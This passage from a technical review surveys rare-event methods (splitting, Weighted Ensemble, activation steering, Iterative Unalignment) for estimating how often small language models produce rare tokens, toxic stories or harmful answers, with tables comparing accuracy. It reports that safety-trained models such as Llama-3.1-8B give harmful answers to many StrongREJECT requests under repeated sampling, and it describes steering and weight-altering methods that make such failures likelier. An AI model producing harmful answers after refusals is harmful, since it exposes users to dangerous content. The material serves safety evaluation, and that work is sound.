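Splitting has worked on discrete problems with similar obstacles. Botev and Kroese (2010), in *Efficient Monte Carlo simulation via the generalized splitting method*, applied it to the puzzle that Walter later used, which has 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions. Botev and Kroese used the same score as Walter, the number of conditions met. Their kernel, a Gibbs sampler, goes through the variables in turn and computes the score with each one set to true and to false. If both values keep the score at or above the level, it picks one at random, and if only one does, it takes that one.

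With 31 levels and about 2.8 million samples, Botev and Kroese estimated that the puzzle has 2,310 solutions, with a relative error of 5.8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples for the same accuracy. The final particles of ten runs included 2,258 different solutions, and a more precise estimate of the total is also 2,258, so the particles apparently reached every solution. The last steps were harder because the score is a whole number. About half of random assignments met the first level, but only one in 87 of the assignments that met 324 conditions met all 325, and no level fits between 324 and 325.

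Glynn, Dolgin and colleagues (2010), in *How to Generate Uniform Samples on Discrete Sets Using the Splitting Method*, report that ordinary Markov chains typically miss some points of such sets. They propose splitting, which can help because the particles spread out before the rising levels divide the space into disconnected regions. Rubinstein, Dolgin and Vaisman (2009), in *The Splitting Method for Decision Making*, use splitting with a Gibbs sampler to decide whether a set of whole-number constraints has a solution. They also count solutions by capture-recapture, the way ecologists estimate a fish population from how many tagged fish they catch again. *Counting with Combined Splitting and Capture-Recapture Methods* (2011) extends the approach to random graphs and to tables of zeros and ones.

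The Gibbs sampler needs much more computation on text. It compares two values for a true-or-false variable but up to 48,262 for a token, and each value needs a run of the model. Resampling one position could use three quarters of the model runs the benchmark allows for a whole estimate. The simpler kernel needs one run per move, but neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tried splitting on the tokens themselves, so its accuracy on the benchmark is unknown.

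### Searching for texts or extrapolating

Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers that search for texts on which the model ranks the target first. ITGIS samples tokens independently but raises the probability of those that, judging by average gradients, make the target more likely. MHIS moves from text to text by replacing one token at a time, using the gradient to guide each replacement, and can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses. Both return an estimate of zero if they find no such text.

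Sometimes no search can find an input that produces a given output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash function is designed to prevent anyone from finding such an input, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Their quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) therefore extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. The last layer produces 512 numbers for each text, and a short fixed calculation turns those into the logits. QLD records these activations for 65,536 random texts and splits each into two parts, its component along one direction that matters for the target and the remainder. It then combines every text's first part with every text's second part, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. QLD's estimate is the share of these for which the target has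 the highest logit. The recombination assumes that the two parts are independent. Even with many more samples, QLD remained worse than the importance samplers, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

Wu and Hilton ranked importance sampling above QLD, but only after using the reference probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates. The correction replaces every zero estimate with a positive constant. Parulekar and Liu point out that someone testing a new model would not have those reference probabilities.

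### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), runs splitting on the 512 numbers instead of the text:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random texts and record the last-layer activations.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and linearly transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In the raw activations a few coordinates have a far larger scale than the rest, so no single step size would suit them all.
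3. Model each whitened coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, with a chance of about 1 in 400 of exceeding 4.75, compared with 1 in a million.
4. Draw 2,000 of the recorded activations as the first particles.
5. Run adaptive splitting with the target's margin as the score, keeping the top 40% at each level and moving every particle 900 times.

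The moves are Langevin moves guided by the gradient of the fitted distribution, not of the margin, so they pull particles towards typical activations.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels and about 40 million evaluations of the margin. Each evaluation repeats only the model's last calculation, but by Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate still takes as much computation as 8 to 10 million runs of the two-layer model. GA-AMLS needs a separate estimate for each of the 256 target tokens, while plain Monte Carlo can count them all from the same texts. Running GA-AMLS on the full set therefore takes as much computation as 2 billion or more plain runs, about half the size of the reference. That many plain runs would measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within about 22%, so on models this small, GA-AMLS saves computation only when the tester cares about a few tokens.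 GA-AMLS should compare better on larger models, because the computation for a full run grows with the number of layers and the computation for the last calculation does not.

### Which estimator came closest?

The ranking depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's loss function has a setting for this, and a small constant that keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. At the symmetric setting, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low both have a loss of about 3. At a setting that penalises underestimates more, the loss is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate. For errors of a factor of 1,000 at that same setting, the loss is about 6 for an overestimate and up to 990 for an underestimate.

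These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Setting | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Symmetric | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

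Without the calibration, the importance samplers rank last throughout because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS performs best at the symmetric setting. Its near tie with QLD on the two-layer model is due to hexadecimal text alone, where its loss was 273 and QLD's was 66. Over the other seven distributions, the average loss is 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

The winning losses are still high. If every estimate were off by a factor of about 110, the average loss would be 17, and a factor of about 1,300 would give 67. A minority of very bad estimates probably accounts for much of the loss.

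QLD tends to overestimate, and the error grows as the target gets rarer. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. Its advantage is largest for the rarest tokens, where the reference probabilities are also noisiest. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger models.

Parulekar and Liu also ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets. Runs for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. Across tokens, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Repeating a run would therefore not reveal that an estimate was a thousand times too low.

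QLD performs best when the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because it is biased upward. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such an estimator may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. But QLD gives no guaranteed upper bound. At this setting, even an estimate a million times too high has a loss of only about 13, so QLD's average loss of 14,600 on hexadecimal text with the two-layer model must come from severe underestimates.

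### Activations that no text produces

GA-AMLS estimates how often an activation drawn from the fitted distribution puts the target first. This equals the probability for real texts only if the fitted distribution is accurate in the region where the target comes first. The recorded activations contain little information about that region, because for a target with probability 10⁻⁷, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 65,536 texts puts it first.

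The fitted distribution can overestimate or underestimate the target's probability. Suppose the network outputs the target only when two coordinates are both high, but one is high only when the text ends in a digit and the other only when it ends in a letter. If each is high in 1% of texts, a fitted distribution with independent coordinates would give the combination a probability of about 10⁻⁴, but no text can produce it. Whitening doesn't prevent this, because uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. A memorised phrase might instead push the activation far outside the usual range, where the fitted distribution has almost no probability. QLD's recombined activations have the same weakness.

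Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution matters, using 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions on the two-layer model. They counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. For hexadecimal text, the number depended heavily on the tails:

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low, hexadecimal text |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
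| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

English words and Python code were much less sensitive. A version whose coordinates tend to be extreme together also removed the one remaining bad hexadecimal estimate, but that improvement is for a single token. The test counts only underestimates, so heavier tails will nearly always score better, even if they make other estimates far too high.

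The default also has the wrong variance. In Parulekar and Liu's pseudocode, each Student-t coordinate has a scale of 1 and so a variance of 5/3, while the whitened activations have a variance of 1. If the real activations were normal and the margin depended on a weighted sum of many coordinates, this alone would make the estimate of a 10⁻⁶ probability about a hundred times too high. The first level probability is measured on the real distribution, because the first particles are real activations, but the later ones are measured on the fitted distribution.

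Parulekar and Liu considered whether poor mixing could explain the bad estimates instead. The acceptance rates were close to the intended 57%, and a particle's score stopped depending on its starting value within about 9 to 13 of the 900 available moves. The other coordinates can depend on their starting values for longer, as in the digit example, but the hexadecimal results suggest that the fitted distribution was the main cause.

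A GA-AMLS run also doesn't produce a failing text. Its final particles are activations, so unlike a misclassified image, they don't prove that the model can fail. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining the estimates with checks on real inputs. A tester could search for a text whose activation is close to a final particle, but failing to find one would not show that none exists.

Real prompts are also not strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular output token could block it, as Wu and Hilton note. They suggest drawing the texts from a second language model instead of sampling each token independently. GA-AMLS could use such texts without modification, because it needs only their activations, whereas importance sampling also needs the probability of each text. Parulekar and Liu leave realistic prompts and longer outputs to future work.

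## Can splitting estimate how often a language model writes harmful text?

In the next-token tests, only the prompt was random. In ordinary use, a language model also picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can refuse the same request thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested several safety-trained models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

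The restart version of splitting is well suited to estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A half-written answer is a list of tokens, so a program can copy it and have the same model continue each copy. This requires no kernel or second model, and there is no simulator state to restore.

### Copying half-written answers

Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting called Weighted Ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Each particle is an unfinished answer with a weight, much like Kahn and Harris's neutrons. The procedure is:

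1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens, up to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into bins of similar text.
4. Share the N places equally among the bins that contain any answers.
5. Fill each bin's places by drawing from its answers, with chances proportional to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
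6. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, skipping the copying at the end. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that the judge counts as harmful.

Suppose that 1,000 partial answers reach the first checkpoint, 990 in one bin and 10 in another. Each bin is then resampled to 500 answers. The 990 are reduced to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each, and the 10 are copied to make 500 with a weight of 0.00002 each. If five of those copies end in harmful text and no other answer does, the estimated probability of harmful text is 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴.

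The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. The committor ψ is the probability that an unfinished answer will end up harmful. The sum of weight times ψ over all particles starts at p, because every empty answer has ψ = p and the weights sum to 1. Extending the answers leaves this sum unchanged on average, because ψ for a piece of text is the average of ψ over the model's continuations. Copying also leaves it unchanged on average. If a bin has total weight W and n places, each copy has weight W/n and its expected ψ is the bin's weighted mean, so the n copies together contribute, on average, what the bin contributed before. Once the answers are finished, ψ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, so the sum equals the estimate, which therefore has mean p.

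The bins do affect the variance, because copying at each checkpoint adds W²/n times the variance of ψ within each bin, summed over the bins. Good bins therefore group answers with similar chances of ending badly. Weighted Ensemble doesn't require knowing those chances, or even which bin is the most dangerous, whereas ordinary splitting has to rank its particles.

### Twenty tokens of a children's story

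Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes stories for young children. In one prompt, a girl tries to open a huge old cabinet. The model continued the story for 20 tokens, and a toxicity classifier scored the continuation. Each run had 14,336 particles and a checkpoint every four tokens. A separate plain Monte Carlo test with 1,048,576 stories estimated the probability of a toxic continuation as 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

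They compared three ways of choosing bins. One used the classifier's score for the unfinished story and another used random bins. The best used the model's internal activations for the first eight tokens and the score after that. They also ran two rivals that learn a proposal for importance sampling, Angell and colleagues' steering method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, with the same number of samples:

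| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, calculated | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score alone | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
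| Steering | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 0.47 |

The last column is the variance of plain sampling with 14,336 stories divided by the method's variance between runs. Liu and colleagues report this ratio only for Weighted Ensemble, and the figures for the other two methods are calculated with the same formula.

Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by how far the average estimate lies from the reference, which is 4% for the best version in the table and 35% for steering. These differences mean very little. The reference contains only about 13 toxic stories, so it is itself uncertain by about 28%. The averages are uncertain as well, by about 25% for the best Weighted Ensemble version and 47% for steering if each method had the stated 40 runs. (The zero rates for Weighted Ensemble on this prompt fit 34 runs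 better.)

The efficiency column is more informative, but 2.16 is probably too high. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and switching points and show only a selection of them. A version that used only the newest token's activations from the third layer scored 1.01. The spread also depends heavily on a few very high estimates, so 40 runs give a poor measurement of it.

Even if the measured gain is accurate, it is modest. A single run of the best version is typically off by about 160%, and reaching a 10% error would take about 3.7 million stories instead of 8 million. In the ideal case, theory gives a relative error of about 3% for this many particles. Text advances by whole tokens, so no score could quite reach that, but the gap is so wide that the bins must still be mixing stories with very different chances of becoming harmful.

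### Judging half a story

The efficiency of 0.38 for the classifier's score alone shows how poorly a judge of finished text can guide an unfinished one. One of the stories that Liu and colleagues traced is about a stubborn donkey, from a different prompt with a failure threshold of 7. Its score was −1.19 after four tokens and fell to −4.13 after eight. It then rose to 0.68, to 6.33, and finally to 9.29, when the donkey kicked something. A program that ranked stories by score at the eighth token would have given this one little chance. (It is also debatable whether a kicking donkey is what a tester means by toxic. The estimate can only be as good as the judge that defines failure.)

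The activations may help because they encode where the text is heading. At each early checkpoint, Liu and colleagues average the final layer's activations over the tokens written so far, compress the average to 32 numbers and group the stories into 12 clusters. The procedure doesn't identify which clusters are likely to lead to toxic stories, but sharing equally among clusters keeps unusual openings in the sample, which is useful if toxic stories tend to start in unusual ways. Later in the story, the classifier has more text to judge, and the method relies on its score instead.

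The selected versions that used activations were more efficient than plain sampling on all four story prompts, while using the score alone was less efficient than plain sampling on two. For testers who can't read a model's activations, Liu and colleagues suggest clustering the unfinished texts with a separate text-embedding model, but they did not test this.

### Harmful requests to Llama

The second test used requests from StrongREJECT and answers of 256 tokens, with 1,024 particles and a checkpoint every 16 tokens. The bins used activations up to token 96 and the judge's score after that. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one request from each of three categories, as the average and spread of five runs. The column for plain sampling gives the spread that 1,024 ordinary answers would have:

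| Category | Reference from 10,000 answers | Plain sampling, calculated spread | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | Weighted Ensemble, score alone | Steering | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 0.50 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.18 ± 0.54 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.60 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.79 ± 0.42 |
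| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0 |

Weighted Ensemble with activations came closest to the reference in all three categories. Liu and colleagues report that it did so in all twelve combinations of six categories and two models, so its lead over the other three methods is unlikely to be luck.

The comparison leaves out plain sampling at this budget, though, and it would have done about as well. Among 1,024 ordinary answers, about 27 would be harmful in the first category and 39 in the second, so the spread of the estimates would be no larger than Weighted Ensemble's. Weighted Ensemble looks better only for illegal goods, where its spread is less than half that of plain sampling, but a spread estimated from five runs can easily be off by a factor of two.

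The competing methods also did unusually badly. A proposal should make failures common, but on the disinformation request both methods gave harmful answers less often than the original model (2.3% of the time for the steered model and 1.6% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo). Each had used 768 of its 1,024 samples for training. These results therefore favour Weighted Ensemble over proposals trained on very little data, and only at probabilities high enough to estimate by plain sampling.

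### Cutting a text and rewriting the end

A kernel can be built for texts as well as images. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a finished text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. For texts of fixed length, the probabilities of the old and new endings cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings rule because the model proposes the ending. Acceptance therefore depends only on the score, as with the conditional sampler for pixels.

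Their method uses soft levels, multiplying the probability of each text by exp(−λφ), where φ is the text's score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. It runs chains at ten increasingly strong biases towards each end of the scale, then combines all the samples with a method related to bridge sampling to recover the original probabilities. Subset simulation could propose new endings in the same way but with a hard level, accepting a new ending whenever the score stays above that level.

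Dorman and colleagues tried this on 100-token stories from an even smaller TinyStories model, using a readability index as one score and the log-probability of the text as the other. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, the method reached parts of both distributions that were orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did. Doubling the chain length changed some far-tail estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude, but no independent reference exists that far into the tails.

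The stories that scored as hardest to read were often unsophisticated. In one, a rhinoceros had a friend whose name was the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the index counts as a very long word. To estimate how often the model writes above a child's level, a tester would need to check separately what the high-scoring stories contain.

Another weakness of rewriting is that a chain tends to keep the opening it started with. Every cut changes the end of the text, but only a cut at the very start changes the first token. Such a cut makes the whole text a fresh draw, which almost never passes the score test at a deep level.

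This may explain why the rewriting sampler was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no failures for those below about 10⁻⁵ when Yang and colleagues tested it on events with known probabilities. They ran it with 1.38 times the computation of their own method, which on ten-token texts takes about as much as 68,000 ordinary samples. If the comparison used texts of that length, the rewriting sampler had the equivalent of about 94,000 samples, and plain sampling would also start to miss events near 10⁻⁵ with that much computation. Dorman and colleagues had used about 8 million rewrites per score, so the comparison shows that the sampler misses very rare events with little computation, but not how it would do with much more.

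### Training a model to fail more often

The main alternatives to splitting on text are importance samplers that learn a proposal. Angell and colleagues build theirs by activation steering. They take the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. To limit the importance weights, they mix the steered model with the original one and can switch back to the original after a set number of tokens. They tune one setting on a tenth of the requests and use it for all of them.

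They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴. The reference estimates are imprecise at that level because each comes from only 10,000 ordinary answers to a request. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, those answers include one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference estimate was zero, so the remaining estimates near 10⁻⁴ tend to be too high. The evidence for needing fewer samples is stronger at probabilities of 10⁻³ and above.

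Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and co-authors applied to language models in 2024, combines a learned proposal with splitting. It trains a "twist" function to rate how promising unfinished texts are, uses the ratings to bias the choice of each next token, and copies the promising texts. The twist function is in effect a learned committor, so for a yes/no failure it has the problem that Yang and colleagues raised about learned scores, which is that failures are too rare to train on. Yang and colleagues note that the steering method also needs examples of failures.

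Iterative Unalignment uses a copy of the model with slightly altered weights as its proposal distribution. In each of 300 rounds, the altered model writes 128 texts, and a gradient step changes its weights to raise a separate, smooth signal that tends to accompany the failure. A penalty keeps the altered model's next-token probabilities close to the original's, and it grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the method estimates the failure probability from fresh samples of the altered model.

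In the main tests, failure meant that a particular token appeared somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The training signal was the average log-probability of that token. The tests used these events because their true probabilities are easy to measure. For every ordinary text, the model gives the exact probability that the token would have come next at each position, so the reference probabilities are accurate to about 1% even near 10⁻⁹. No other test of rare generated text has references this accurate.

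For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including training. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of its estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The savings were smaller for more complicated events, at best 35-fold when three given words had to appear in order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order.

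The training saves computation only for rare events. Plain sampling needs about 3/p texts for 95% of its estimates of a probability p to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The training takes as much computation as generating roughly 68,000 texts, so the two methods take equal computation at a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. At the percentages in the Llama table, plain sampling would take less computation than Iterative Unalignment.

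The 800-fold gain should not be carried over to harmful text or compared directly with Weighted Ensemble's 2.16. The probability of a given token is a nearly perfect training signal, and nobody has an equally good one for "this answer helps someone write a phishing email". Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step towards the failure, such as an agent issuing a delete command, but in their early experiments errors grew as the signal became less closely related to the event. Splitting has the same problem with its scores. A poor signal is more dangerous for a learned proposal, though, which can miss a whole type of failure without warning, whereas Weighted Ensemble always samples from the original model.

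### When the definition of harm changes

Samples written by the original model can also be reused. If a company revises its policy on harmful content, a tester can apply the new judge to the stored answers from a Weighted Ensemble run and add up the weights of those it marks as harmful. The new estimate is also unbiased, since the proof holds for any event. A proposal trained for the old policy will have produced few of the answers that only the new policy counts as harmful.

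Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold on a story prompt after the runs were finished, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Weighted Ensemble's average estimate was then 1% from the new reference, while the estimates from steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo were about 60% too low. The new reference is based on about 300 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 6%, which is too little to explain the 60% shortfall.

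Plain samples are just as reusable, and the Weighted Ensemble estimate is only guaranteed to be correct on average. If the new policy covers answers that begin in an ordinary way, the run will have thinned them out at the early checkpoints, and the few that remain will have large weights. The new estimate could then be noisier than one from the same number of plain samples.

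## How far can a very small estimate be trusted?

A splitting run can return a precise, repeatable estimate that is a hundred times too low. Suppose a system has two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and fails when x₁ exceeds 5 or x₂ exceeds 4. The first event has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the second 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so x₂ causes about 99% of failures. Suppose also that the score is x₁ − 5 for every input that doesn't fail, and zero or more for every input that does. This score reaches zero exactly at failure, as it should, but it doesn't change with x₂ until the system fails. An image classifier could behave like this if a small pattern of pixels changed its answer only when the pattern was complete.

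A run with 1,000 particles and p₀ = 0.1 pushes x₁ up to 5 in seven populations but does not push x₂. Even if the moves refresh x₂ completely at every level, the run makes only 7,000 draws of x₂, and each exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The expected number of such draws is 0.22, so about 80% of runs have none. Those runs give estimates of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, 110 times too low. Their estimates agree to within about 24%, and a 95% interval computed from one of them would run from about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

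Exact draws from the distribution above each level would avoid the problem. Inputs that fail through x₂ pass every level, so they make up about a quarter of the distribution above the fourth level, which corresponds to x₁ = 3.72. But a kernel that starts from ordinary values of x₂ reaches them only about once in 30,000 draws.

When a particle does land above x₂ = 4, it passes every later level, and its copies take over the population. The estimate then depends on when this happened:

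| First population with a particle above x₂ = 4 | Share of runs | Estimate | Compared with the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 times too low |
| Fourth to seventh | 11% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 to 110 times too low |
| Third | 3% | 10⁻⁵ | 3 times too low |
| Second | 3% | 10⁻⁴ | 3 times too high |
| First | 3% | 10⁻³ | 31 times too high |

If the levels are fixed in advance, the average over all runs still equals the true probability. The 3% of runs that end near 10⁻³ contribute about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to that average, which is nearly all of it. Hardly any run comes within a factor of two of the true probability. A tester who makes five runs has about an even chance of getting five similar estimates, all about 110 times too low. If one run is much higher than the rest, the tester may be tempted to discard it as a glitch, although it is the only run that found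 the main cause of failure.

### Breitung's counterexamples

The example above is a variation on one in Karl Breitung's *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2019), which collects several counterexamples to subset simulation. In his version, one component fails above 5 and another below −4. Breitung points out that many different scores describe the same failure region. If the score is the distance to the nearer limit, subset simulation gives the expected answer.

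Another of his examples has become a standard test. Failure means that x₁ exceeds 4 or x₂ exceeds 5, so the two probabilities are the same as before with the inputs swapped. The score is the larger of two functions, each made of two straight pieces:

- 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, then x₁ − 4
- x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, then 0.1x₂ − 0.5

At first the score rises ten times faster with x₂ than with x₁, so the particles move toward large x₂. Later the score rises faster with x₁. To pass the level that one input in a hundred passes, an input needs x₂ above 2.33 or x₁ above 3.73, and only about 1% of the inputs that pass do so through x₁. With 500 particles, the population from which the run picks its survivors contains on average only half a particle with x₁ above 3.73, although x₁ causes nearly all the failures.

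In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran subset simulation 100 times on this function with 500 samples per level. In 77 runs, no sample reached the main failure region and the estimate was far too low. The other 23 runs reached it and overestimated the failure probability. The mean was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, reasonably close to the reference of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but almost no individual estimate was near it.

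Breitung's third example concerns the input distribution. Failure means that 1.5x₁² + x₂² exceeds 52. Both inputs are normal, except that above 3.5, x₂ has a Pareto tail, which falls off much more slowly. Near the centre the score rises faster with x₁, so the samples move towards x₁ = ±5.9. But the heavy tail makes failure through x₂ more than two hundred times likelier than failure through x₁, and the run misses it. Breitung calls this extrapolation, because the run follows the shape of the problem near the centre into a region where that shape has changed.

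### Remedies and what they cost

Kinnear and DiazDelaO's remedy, later renamed niching subset simulation, divides the input space at each level and starts an independent run in each part. Each part keeps its own best particles, so particles can remain in a region where the score rises slowly even if it rises faster elsewhere. They report that the method outperforms ordinary subset simulation for a wide range of settings. Because it has to divide the space using the particles it already has, it would help little when the score is flat until failure.

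Kanjilal and Bect divide the space by direction from the origin. Each bin of directions has its own levels, which rise until the bin reaches failure or its estimated contribution becomes negligible. They ran the method 10,000 times on Breitung's piecewise function. The table converts their error on the logarithmic scale into a typical factor, and the last column gives the relative error of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations:

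| Method | Samples per level | Evaluations | Spread between runs | Typical error factor | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subset simulation | 500 | 4,527 | 290% | 78 | 263% |
| Ordinary subset simulation | 4,000 | 29,347 | 92% | 5 | 103% |
| Two well-placed bins | 500 | 4,816 | 133% | 3 | 255% |
| Two well-placed bins | 4,000 | 37,845 | 40% | 1.5 | 91% |
| Two badly placed bins | 500 | 5,093 | 296% | 76 | 248% |
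| Two badly placed bins | 4,000 | 39,787 | 96% | 6 | 89% |

On this function, ordinary subset simulation is about as accurate as plain Monte Carlo. Well-placed bins cut the spread of its estimates by more than half, but bins that put the main failure region together with half of the minor one bring no improvement. Kanjilal and Bect expect engineers to place the bins using what they know about how a system fails. Without that knowledge, the default is one bin for each combination of signs, which would mean 2⁷⁸⁴ bins for a digit image.

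They also tested a function that fails when x₁x₂ is above 12 or below −12, which gives four equally likely failure regions. In the run they show, ordinary subset simulation lost some regions, but its estimates of the total probability were slightly more accurate than those of the directional method. When the regions are alike, the particles that remain in one can make up for those lost from another. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the run found every failure region, which matters if the tester wants to fix the failures.

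Running splitting with several different scores and comparing the estimates takes more computation but needs no knowledge of the failure regions. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their five learned scores for digits gave estimates that agreed to within about 0.4%. They also scored jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, using the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether text is unsafe. On jailbreaks, a score that had worked well on digits was off by 57% on average, while one based on the activations' main direction of variation was off by 2.6%. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The disagreement between the two scores would have alerted a tester who tried both. Agreement is weaker evidence that an estimate is right, because scores built on the same activations can miss the same failures.

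### Can a run give an upper bound?

A regulator would like a number that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not provide one, because it limits only overestimates. Its proof uses the ratio of the running estimate to the true probability of the current level. If the measured share at each level is on average no higher than the true share, the average of this ratio is at most 1 at every level. By Ville's inequality, the ratio then reaches 20 at some level in at most 5% of runs. For the final estimate alone, the simpler Markov inequality is enough, since any nonnegative unbiased estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time.

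An estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore suggests that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. The example with x₂ is consistent with the theorem. About 3% of its runs are 31 times too high, which is within the allowed 5%, and the theorem does not limit underestimates, such as the 80% of runs that are 110 times too low. The theorem's condition also holds only approximately. The measured share at intermediate levels is always p₀, so the condition requires the true share to be at least p₀ every time. When a level is set from a finite sample, the true share is slightly below p₀ about half the time.

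Kanjilal and Bect's method also computes an upper bound for each bin that hasn't reached failure, and stops when these bounds add up to less than 0.1% of the total. Each bound is a product of measured shares, so it leaves out anything the particles in that bin missed, and the true value can be higher. Deep-PrAE does give an upper bound on the true probability, but only if its monotonicity assumption holds. The rule of 3 for plain Monte Carlo also gives an upper bound, with no assumption about scores or moves.

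### How far down has anyone checked?

An estimate can be compared with the truth only where a reference exists. These are the deepest comparisons for each kind of task, with the uncertainty of the reference at that depth:

| Task | Reference | Smallest probability compared | Error of the reference there | Result of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark detector, 20 inputs (Guyader and colleagues) | Exact formula | 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | None | Spread matched theory |
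| Collision network, 6 inputs (Webb and colleagues) | 10¹⁰ plain draws | About 3 × 10⁻⁷ (10⁻⁶·⁵) | 2% | Accurate at p₀ = 0.1, biased at larger p₀ |
| Next token of a small language model (Parulekar and Liu) | 2³² plain texts | 10⁻⁹ | 48% | Some estimates over 1,000 times too low |
| Toxic children's stories (Liu and colleagues) | About 10⁶ plain stories | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | Average close, single runs off by about 160% |
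| Simulated traffic (Innes and Ramamoorthy) | 10⁵ plain drives | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 45% | Average seven times too high |
| ImageNet certificates (Tit and colleagues) | None | – | – | Used at 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Floor for a zero estimate on digits (Webb and colleagues) | None | – | – | Used at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |

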